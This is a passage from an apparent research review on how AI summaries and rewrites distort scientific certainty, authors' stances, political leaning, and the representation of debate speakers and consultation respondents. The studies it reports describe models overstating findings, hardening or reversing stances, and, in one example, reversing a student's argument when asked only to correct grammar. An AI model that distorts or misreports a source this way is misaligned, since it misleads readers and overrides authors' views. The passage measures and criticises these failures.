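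The effect of temperature is less clear. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. If a word has probability p, the model picks it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the next word is "reduced" with probability 0.6 or "reduces" with probability 0.4. The model picks "reduced" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 64% of the time at 0.7. At 0 it always picks the more likely word.

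Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found that their five models altered certainty more often at temperature 0, mostly by increasing it. The two studies used different models and measured different errors, but both results make sense because a model at temperature 0 writes the most likely word every time, whether that is a cautious word or a confident one like "reduces".

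### Does the wider wording matter?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critical essay on the study, Grawitch argues that abstracts are an unfairly strict standard because they are the most guarded part of a paper, while readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Some of the shifts are indeed slight. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and the coders counted it as an error when Claude wrote that the diet "should be considered".

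But the result was similar for summaries of full articles, where the odds of a broad conclusion were 6.7 times as high as in the articles themselves. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different places. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summariser that reads only the abstract may therefore start from a claim that the researchers had already overstated.

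Grawitch also points out that the coding does not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee chose not to judge whether the broader claims were warranted. They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants that text's conclusions, and that its authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence. Comparing a summary with the text's own conclusions is the right test of faithfulness, even if the broader claim is true. For example, one trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That may be true, but the trial's conclusion did not go that far. However, this test does not show whether a broader claim is inaccurate. Utrecht University's press statement,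 *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study measured only whether the conclusions were broader than those in the source.

Readers think a conclusion applies slightly more widely when it is written as a present-tense generic than when it is in the past tense, which suggests that they don't fully supply the missing limits themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to read 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, some as generics, some in the past tense and some hedged. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, and past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics.

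The reader's expertise matters about as much. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. A scientist may therefore write a generic expecting readers to interpret it more cautiously than laypeople do. Laypeople also read the past-tense versions more broadly than these experts did, so changing the tense would only partly solve the problem.

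ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the generics as even broader than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a typical positive finding, 6% of the people who chose a wording picked the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 picked it in 52% of its runs. This tendency may help explain why generics are so common in AI summaries, although choosing a wording in a survey differs from summarising a paper.

Another objection is that the ten models are now out of date. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably get the same errors, but he used only one article. Peters and Chin-Yee answer that others can apply their method to any new model. In their own results, newer versions did not consistently do better. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA's excess of broad conclusions rose from 31 to 69 between versions, and Claude's from −1 to 20, while ChatGPT-4.5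 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

More capable models do not seem to avoid the problem either. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra classified 98% of Zyskind's 40 questions as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, this gap tended to be larger in the more capable ones.

The exact percentages from 2025 should still not be applied to current products, though researchers who study AI often make this mistake. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers generalise from the models tested to "AI" as a whole.

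### Summaries of clinical trials

Overstatement is most dangerous when readers act on what a summary says. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed trials from a public registry, separately for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for handling statistics and 2.29 for factual accuracy, but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that the record did not support.

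This is a small sample, and nobody checked the annotator's scores. The category of unsupported claims also mixes different errors, including both exaggerated benefits and true remarks about how the drug works. A more secure finding concerns the entailment test Williams used to score all 1,800 summaries. Its scores had practically no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that increase is therefore weak evidence that they made fewer such claims.

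### How often scholars misreport their sources

Human scholars also misreport the work they cite. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 statements in medical publications against their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements contained an error and that 8.0% contained a major one, which usually means the source did not support the statement at all. One major error was a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

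An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported higher rates of 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones. Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of works cited, which inflates the rate because authors often cite the same work more than once. When Baethge and Jergas divided by an estimate of the number of cited statements instead, the total error rate in those studies fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and reported 14.5%. The studies cover publications from 1984 to 2022, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT, and the error rate did not change over that period.

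The human figure of 16.9% can't be fairly compared with the 26% to 73% for AI summaries, because the first is a rate per statement and the second is a rate per summary. If 8% of statements contained a major error and the errors were independent, 57% of texts with ten cited statements would contain at least one. The definitions of an error also differ. A change from past to present tense would rarely count as a citation error, but citing a review instead of the original study often does, even if the statement is correct. Scholars also cite sources to support their own arguments, sometimes from memory, while the AI models were given the text and only had to summarise it.

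Comparisons are fairer when people and models start from the same research, and so far people have done better in them. One such comparison used summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, although its writers are experts addressing other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to promote their research, might exaggerate more. Belem and colleagues also applied their judge to real news reports of the 397 findings. The human-written versions differed in certainty from the original in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the AI rewrites. The comparison is inexact because the journalists could choose what to report and draw on other material, but it suggests that the models changed certainty for reasons beyond copying the habits of science news.

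## Does an author's stance survive AI rewriting and summary?

Rewriting can change which side an author appears to take, as well as how certain they sound. Ortega and Lind doubt that their cigarette tax would work on adults, but someone who reads only an AI version of their paper might think they reject the idea outright, have no opinion, or even support it. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) call such changes stance drift and measure how often they happen when a language model writes an argument for a given stance and a second call to the same model identifies the stance from that argument.

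### Measuring stance drift

Each trial starts with a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model writes an argument for that stance in at most 100 words, without naming the stance. A fresh call to the model is then given only the proposition and the argument, and classifies the argument as one of the five stances. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each stance on each of 112 debate topics.

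The results for one proposition fill a table with five rows and five columns, known as a transition matrix. Each entry is a probability:

T(i, j) = probability that the second call picks stance j when the first call had to argue for stance i

Every row adds up to 1. If all stances survived, the diagonal entries, T(1, 1) to T(5, 5), would each be 1 and the rest would be 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries, taken over all five stances and all the propositions. For GPT-5.4 it is:

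(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

The nine models scored between 0.438 and 0.686, while picking stances at random would score 0.2. GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5.4, scored highest. The next table shows GPT-5.4's errors.

| Assigned stance | Recovered | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | "Agree", or a stance on the opposite side (0.2% each) |
| Agree | 14.7% | "Agree strongly" (77.7%) |
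| Neutral | 70.3% | Any stance for or against (29.7%) |
| Disagree | 13.6% | "Disagree strongly" (86.3%) |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | A stance on the opposite side (1.1%) |

GPT-5.4 lost 0.407 of a possible 1. Mild stances turning into strong ones (polarisation) accounted for 0.328 of that, neutral stances turning into opinions for 0.059, and reversed stances (flips) for 0.018. Polarisation was the largest kind of drift in seven of the nine models. In the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open model from Google, flips were the largest, at about 0.18 in each. Liu and colleagues noticed that flips often occurred with propositions containing words like "ban" and with arguments containing several negations, but they did not test this.

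The stance preservation rate gives all five stances equal weight, so it can differ greatly from the rate for a particular group of authors. GPT-5.4's rate would be about 0.99 if every author held a strong view, but about 0.14 if every author held a mild one, as Ortega and Lind do about adults.

### Attempts to reduce the drift

The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.570 without any. Reading each argument five times with the answer options shuffled gave 0.569, and adding three worked examples to the prompts gave 0.573. Having the model choose a stance in words before converting it to a letter gave 0.589 according to the paper's text, but the scores listed for the five stances average 0.559, which would be slightly below the 0.570 baseline. Asking the model to check its own work gave 0.586.

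Checking helped GPT-5.4 more. In the writing call, the model compared its draft with the assigned stance and revised it if they did not match. In the reading call, it checked its answer against the argument. These checks raised the rate from 0.593 to 0.613. Telling the model to check as an impartial third party raised it to 0.637. Also setting its reasoning effort to medium, so that it worked through more steps before answering, raised it to 0.775.

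The improvement had side effects. With third-party checking alone, the share of "agree" stances that flipped to the opposite side rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. The extra reasoning cut that share to 1.0% but lowered the survival rate of neutral stances from 72.1% to 60.7%.

Almost all of the gain came from judging the strength of a stance better. If a stance counts as preserved whenever the reader recovers the correct side, or neutrality, regardless of strength, GPT-5.4 scores 0.923 with the ordinary prompts and 0.913 with the most effective remedy, third-party checking and extra reasoning. That remedy therefore doesn't help a reader who only wants to know whether an author is for or against something.

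### Can people tell "agree" from "agree strongly"?

The line between "agree" and "agree strongly" is fuzzy, and the task blurs it further. A writer who has only 100 words and isn't allowed to state the stance will probably list reasons for one side and leave out the other. The text then reads as strong agreement even if the writer meant something milder. If this is right, the test itself produces much of the measured polarisation.

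Some evidence from the study counts against an unclear border between mild and strong stances as the explanation. An unclear border should produce errors in both directions, but in all nine models mild stances became strong more often than strong ones became mild. People could also tell mild from strong disagreement. Nine volunteers each labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. Their majority label distinguished "disagree" from "disagree strongly" correctly in 39 of 40 cases, while GPT-5.4 read all 20 of the mild arguments as strong.

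An individual volunteer's label matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, and a single reading by GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2% of the time. This comparison favours the volunteers, because each volunteer's own label counted towards the majority. It also used only nine people and one proposition, which was about AI.

The volunteers' labels also show which errors GPT-5.4 made as a writer. A majority of volunteers identified the assigned stance in 74 of the 100 arguments. Of the 26 failures, 20 were the arguments GPT-5.4 wrote when told to "agree" that AI should be abandoned. In all 20, it argued against abandoning AI. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." When told to agree strongly, it argued for abandoning AI every time. It may have treated mild agreement as a request for moderation, and a moderate view of AI is that people should keep using it.

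A more serious limit is that the experiment has no human author. The "author" is a letter on a scale, and the model writes all the words. Real authors choose words that carry their stance, and a summariser can copy those words or stay close to them. The stance preservation rate therefore measures what happens when one person drafts with AI and another reads with AI, not how often AI misstates an article that a person wrote.

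### Posts and essays that people wrote

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve human-written social media posts on six contested subjects, including abortion and feminism, and to turn human-written arguments on eight subjects into posts. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human posts of known stance. It classified about 87% of the original posts correctly.

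The models shifted opinions in consistent directions on most subjects, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The average opinions of supporters and opponents moved the same way, whereas stronger wording alone would have pushed the two groups further apart. The shifts therefore can't be explained just by the fact that one of the three requests was to make the post more engaging, which might be expected to strengthen opinions. The main results leave out posts that changed sides, since a user would probably refuse to publish them, but including those posts gave similar results.

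The opinion expressed in a model's own statements explains part of the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted each model for a statement on each subject and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion in that statement and the direction in which the model moved other people's posts. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements about it were favourable but they still made posts about it less favourable. A model's statement on a subject is therefore an unreliable predictor of how the model will change an author's text.

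In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) instead found a shift towards neutrality. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. About half of those 55 had the model write a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone (a rise from 30% to 51%, for example, would be an increase of this size).

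This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial usually gives. Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them. The opening questionnaire covered attitudes to AI and writing but not to money, so nobody can check whether an essay departed from its author's view. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, so authors may not object even when they notice a change.

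### Editing for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues also used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. To compare the AI revisions with the students' own, they converted every essay into a vector and measured how far each revision moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved a short distance in many directions, while the models' revisions moved farther and in a shared direction.

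Even when asked to edit for grammar, a model could change the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps" from the second. The edit made the student's conclusion firmer but reversed the reason for it, so the conclusion no longer followed.

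The averages suggest that such changes are uncommon when a model has only grammar to fix. On one of the vector measures, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's comments and by 0.033 to 0.042 with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them had conflicting instructions. The study's "minimal" edits moved the essays much further, but for those edits the models were told to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which calls for more than minimal changes.

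Vector distance, like BERTScore, is also a crude measure of stance, because swapping "perks" and "cons" may barely change an essay's vector. The study gives striking examples of changed conclusions but no count of how many of the 86 essays had one. A better test would have people rate each essay's stance before and after editing, using the five-point scale from *Stance Drift*.

Changes in tone don't show whether an author's stance has survived either, since an argument can sound gloomier or more emotional and still support the same side. In *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), older open models rewrote argumentative texts in English and German to improve them. The models shortened the longer texts by about 5% to 37%, mostly by merging sentences. They made the English texts more negative in tone but the very short German ones more positive. Abdulhai's team found that AI revisions of the student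 essays contained more positive words and more negative words.

Abdulhai and her co-authors also looked at professional writing, using 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Detection software attributed one review of each paper to a person and one to AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores averaged 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract overstates this gap as a full point. The two reviews of each paper came from different reviewers, so the gap does not show that AI changed anyone's verdict.

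### Why one study finds polarisation and another neutrality

*Stance Drift* and the essay trial both used GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model doesn't explain why their results differ. In *Stance Drift*, it turned 59% of "agree" stances and 64% of "disagree" stances into strong ones, but only 4% and 0.4% into neutral ones. In the essay trial, people who used it heavily produced more neutral essays.

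The instructions were very different, however. The prompt in *Stance Drift* tells the model to argue for a particular stance, so a model that follows it thoroughly will produce a one-sided text. The essay writers could ask whatever they liked, including open questions. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model began its answer by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Someone who pastes such an answer into an essay gets a balanced text, whatever their own view.

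A model given a stance to argue for may therefore exaggerate it, while a model without one may cautiously survey both sides. Neither study tested this directly, and some of the neutrality could reflect which participants chose to rely on AI. But this explanation also fits the results of Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose models worked from a post with a clear stance and rarely left it unchanged. An author who wants help with a draft should state the position and its strength explicitly, and check both afterwards.

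### Political leaning in news summaries

Earlier research on stance concentrated on news. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) had six systems, including ChatGPT, summarise 500 news articles, then used a classifier to label each article and summary as left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries received a different label from their article, and about a quarter moved to a partisan extreme. These systems are now obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

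The human-written summaries that researchers used to train and test such systems did no better. The label changed in 57.0% of the summaries in a CNN and Daily Mail collection and 60.8% of those in a BBC collection. A summariser trained on these examples would learn to change the label too.

The labels may be unreliable, though. Among the BBC summaries, which are mostly the journalists' own introductions, 52% moved to the right and under 9% to the left. Half of the journalists are unlikely to have given their own stories a right-wing introduction. The classifier was trained on American political news, so it more likely mislabeled short British sentences.

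P3SUM itself is a summariser that tries to keep the article's leaning. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random values for every word position and refines the whole summary over many steps, 1,000 in this case. This allows the classifier to judge a complete draft at each step, which it could not do if the model wrote one word at a time. The correction works as follows:

corrected draft = draft + λ × (direction that most increases the probability of the article's label)

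The draft here is a set of numbers representing possible words, and λ controls how strongly the classifier influences it. If the article is centrist but the draft looks left-wing, the correction favours words that the classifier associates with the centre.

P3SUM kept the label in 54% to 55% of summaries across three news collections, and the best competing system kept it in 49% to 54%. Switching off P3SUM's correction lowered its rate on political news from 54% to 34%.

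It is less clear whether the summarisation method preserves the author's view, because the same classifier steers and scores the summaries, so a summariser can score well by learning the classifier's mistakes. In one of the study's examples, the classifier gave the label "right" to a summary saying that Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change, and few readers would agree with that label. The three labels are also too coarse to represent most positions. A writer on the left can oppose a left-wing policy, for example, and a summary could reverse that opposition without changing the label. An independent classifier, or preferably human readers, should have scored the summaries.

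### What happens when AI rewrites a text repeatedly?

An author may polish an article with one AI tool, a website may summarise it with another, and a reader's assistant may shorten that summary again. Small changes could accumulate, much as errors did when scribes copied from earlier copies. A transition matrix can show how this happens. The invented example below has three stances and assumes that the probabilities of moving from one stance to another are the same for every rewrite.

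| Original stance | After one rewrite (strong / mild / neutral) | After two rewrites (strong / mild / neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.13 / 0.01 |
| Mild | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.23 / 0.11 |
| Neutral | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.23 / 0.51 |

The figures for two rewrites come from multiplying the one-step matrix by itself. For example, a mild stance can end up strong by three routes. It can become strong immediately and stay strong, remain mild and then become strong, or become neutral and then strong:

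0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66

The stance preservation rate falls from 0.67 after one rewrite to 0.53 after two. After many rewrites, the probabilities of a strong, mild or neutral stance approach 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 regardless of the author's original stance, so the text no longer indicates what that stance was.

The calculation assumes that only the current stance affects the next one. Real rewriting may differ, because the next model sees a whole text and may find other clues in it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) points out that the text is all that passes from one model to the next in such a chain. Once a rewrite has removed every trace of a qualifier, later models can restore it only by guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest studying longer chains this way but have not done so.

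Researchers test how changes accumulate with transmission chains, in which each participant reproduces the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study human memory (*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026). Many of these experiments now use language models instead of people.

In June 2026, Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase each sentence up to five times, with each model working from its own previous version. Most of the change in certainty came at the first paraphrase for scientific findings, but increases in certainty continued after that for sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly the same.

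The radiology sentences used words expressing uncertainty about three times as often as the scientific ones (4.84 per hundred words, compared with 1.54). This could plausibly explain the difference, because each paraphrase had more qualifiers left to remove, but the experiment does not prove it. Belem's team also note that nobody has run the same test on people, so it is unclear whether a chain of human paraphrasers would preserve the original level of certainty any better.

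Longer chains of rewriting do not always reach a stable wording. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) followed texts through 50 rounds of rephrasing. When the models chose words with some randomness, some texts kept changing and others cycled among a few wordings. Texts translated repeatedly from English to French and back tended to stabilise early. Even a stable wording may be unfaithful, because a chain can settle on a version that has already lost the author's stance.

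*Lost Before Translation* extended its chains to 100 rewrites, then recruited people to read either the original or the final version. This design is useful for studying stance because it measures what readers take away, not just how much the wording has changed.

An older experiment by Perez and colleagues helps to explain why chains can drift in one direction. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), they found that the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of texts moved towards particular values over successive rewrites, whatever the starting point. The model of opinion in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study has a similar feature. It treats a rewritten opinion as a mixture of the author's opinion, x, and a point ν towards which the AI pulls every text:

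rewritten opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the weight that the author's opinion keeps in a rewrite. Suppose an author scores 0.2, which is clearly against a proposal, the AI pulls the score towards 0.7, and m is 0.8. One rewrite moves the score to 0.30, which still reads as opposition. Five rewrites move it to 0.54, just on the side of support, although no single rewrite changes it by more than 0.1. Someone who compared each version only with the one before might never notice the change.

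Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this formula to people who influence each other on a social network. In their model, each person's opinion depends partly on their original view and partly on their neighbours' views as rewritten by AI. The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour who repeats one opinion to everybody, and the total shift in opinion can be much larger than the shift in any one post. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations on data from real networks, so they show only what could happen.

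Software can prevent this kind of accumulation by basing every new summary on the author's original text instead of an earlier summary. That would have helped most with the radiology reports. It would have made little difference to the scientific findings, because most of the distortion occurred in the first paraphrase.

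## Who is left out or misstated when AI summarises a debate?

A debate summary has to represent many speakers in a few hundred words, so it can treat a speaker unfairly just by leaving them out. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied this problem in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. (The argument-graph method described earlier, which Cunningham and Cross also worked on, tracks arguments but not who made them.) Five models each summarised every debate in four ways, using both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript for each, producing 2,000 summaries.

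### Scoring each speaker separately

The researchers gave another model a summary and a speaker's name, and asked it to recover the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that person. They then compared the result with the original speech, using BERTScore to measure similarity of meaning:

debate score = average over all speeches of BERTScore(speech, what the summary attributes to its speaker)

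A speaker the summary leaves out scores 0. Three experts checked the recovery step for 30 speakers and judged it accurate in 96% of cases.

This is better than scoring the summary as a whole. Suppose, for example, that John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole summary | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
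|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The accurate paraphrase scores lowest on both whole-summary measures. Swapping two people's views keeps most of a summary's words and topics, so it lowers both scores less than harmless rewording does. When summaries are scored by speaker, the paraphrase scores higher than the two bad summaries, but only by about 0.05, and still far below the faithful summary that stays close to the original wording.

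A low BERTScore recall indicates that the summary omitted much of a speech, and low precision indicates that it misrepresented the speaker.

### Speaking order, language and party

Speaking order had the largest effect. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, both Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle. Other researchers had already found that language models make less use of the middle of a long text.

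For each model, Cunningham's team fitted a curve that predicts a speaker's score from x, the point in the debate at which the speech came (0 is the start and 1 is the end). For Claude Sonnet 4 the curve is:

log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

For a speaker halfway through the debate, the right-hand side is −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17, compared with 0.46 for the first speaker. The worst time to speak was about two-thirds of the way through. The next table gives the scores the curves predict for all five models, for an ordinary request and for the most effective remedy, which is explained below.

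| Model | Ordinary request (start / middle / end) | With the remedy (start / middle / end) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

GPT-5 was the exception. Its scores fell a little as the debate went on but showed no significant dip in the middle, and even its lowest score was more than double Sonnet's at the same point. However, the curves don't adjust for summary length, and a model that writes longer summaries has more room to include everyone's views.

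Members who spoke less widely used languages also scored lower than English speakers, though the effect was smaller than that of speaking order. The study shows the language and party gaps only in charts, without exact figures. The researchers had expected the official English translations to remove the language penalty, but it remained. The summarising models may not be the main cause. Parliament often translated through a third language, which can lose details, and the software that compares an English summary with an Estonian speech may be worse at Estonian. The sample also contained few speeches in the smallest languages.

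The Claude models' summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties. Phi-4's summaries did too, but the difference appeared only after the researchers reduced the effect of speaking order, which had hidden it. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries left out more of what the other parties had said.

The evidence that the models did not misrepresent some parties more than others is weaker. The researchers gave speakers full marks for precision when a summary left them out, since it attributed nothing false to them. This makes the parties that the models often left out look accurately represented. BERTScore can also miss a reversed stance, so a member who opposed a tax could score well for precision even if the summary said they supported it.

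The debates are about twenty years old because Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that term. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may handle long debates at least as well as GPT-5 did.

### Asking for equal attention, and a better remedy

The simplest remedy, telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers", had no significant effect on any model's order bias. It made GPT-5 worse overall, lowering its predicted score in the middle of a debate from 0.42 to 0.28. The study did not test why. An instruction can change how a model plans a summary without improving its use of the middle of a long transcript. GPT-5 already used the middle fairly well, and may have followed the instruction by mentioning all of a debate's roughly 25 speeches, each too briefly to convey what was said.

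Splitting the task into three steps reduced the order bias in all five models. The model first summarised each speech on its own, under fixed headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal, so that no speech was in the middle of a longer text. It then summarised all the positions together, then all the issues, all the arguments and all the proposals. Finally, it merged the four results. Without the middle step, the bias fell significantly only for GPT-5, and it got worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

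The fixed headings may matter. Cunningham and colleagues review earlier research in which summarising in stages improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but made summaries of other kinds of text worse.

The remedy makes scores more even across speakers, but doesn't always raise them overall. With Sonnet, middle speakers' scores rose by 0.09 while first speakers' scores fell by 0.08. With Haiku, scores became more even mostly because first speakers' scores fell. The differences between languages and parties also remained. Choosing a better model made more difference than the remedy, since GPT-5 with an ordinary request scored higher than Sonnet with the remedy at all three points in the debate.

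### Minority views in public deliberations

The order in which a model reads contributions to a debate seems to matter less when they are short. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on opinions from members of the public and found no meaningful effect of order. However, the paper mentions "order bias" in its list of contributions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it as having found such a bias.

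However, the summaries represented minority views less well. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each contributor whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well the summaries represented them, people who said yes scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software instead picked out the opinions with the most unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by at most 0.002. The scores come from the small trained judge described earlier, which agrees only moderately with people, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size.

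The people who felt they were in the minority were almost entirely different from those whose opinions the software flagged as unusual. One person who felt in the minority was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, but many others shared that view. The software flagged an opinion from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary can omit the kombucha example without misleading readers about the debate, but omitting the doubts about tariffs makes opinion look more settled than it is.

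### Dissent in government consultations

In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on its AI strategy. It received 64,600 responses, and officials used language models to analyse them before publishing a report. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared two six-sentence summaries from the report with about 2,500 responses on education and 2,750 on trust. Each response's coverage score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the closest sentence in the summary. Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average.

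By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. These figures are little help in judging the summaries, because about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores lies that far below its average. A much better summary could give the same result. Looking at which groups had low scores is more informative.

| Group of responses | Topic | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
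| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 0.0% |

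Mahajan concludes that the summaries mostly excluded dissent. Four of the five worst-covered groups in the table fit that conclusion, but the measure gives some odd results. It counts half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation as excluded, although the summary on trust opens with transparency. Sceptics about AI in education were among the best represented.

Mahajan acknowledges that a low score doesn't prove exclusion. A summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement" includes the worry but would score only moderately. It also makes the respondent sound much less firm. The audit also can't show that AI caused the gaps, because officials reviewed the models' work and drafted the report, and Mahajan had no fully human summary to compare with the report.

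The government also asked 28 experts for advice and had AI analyse their 32 reports. The law professor Michael Geist compared the official summary with the reports, which are public. Some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. According to Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the official summary presented trust as an agreed objective and left out most of this disagreement.

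Geist based his comparison partly on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, which he had asked to include areas of disagreement. They did, which suggests that AI need not smooth over a dispute if someone asks about it. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people put their own spin on such summaries all the time, so the officials may have been responsible for the change.

British evaluations are more favourable, but they cover a narrower task. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested a government tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. In a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers agreed completely with each other for only 65%. Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so the tool missed themes about three times as often as it wrongly included them. The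 evaluators also checked whether these changes affected the ranking of themes, but they left out themes with under 5% of responses, where many minority views would be.

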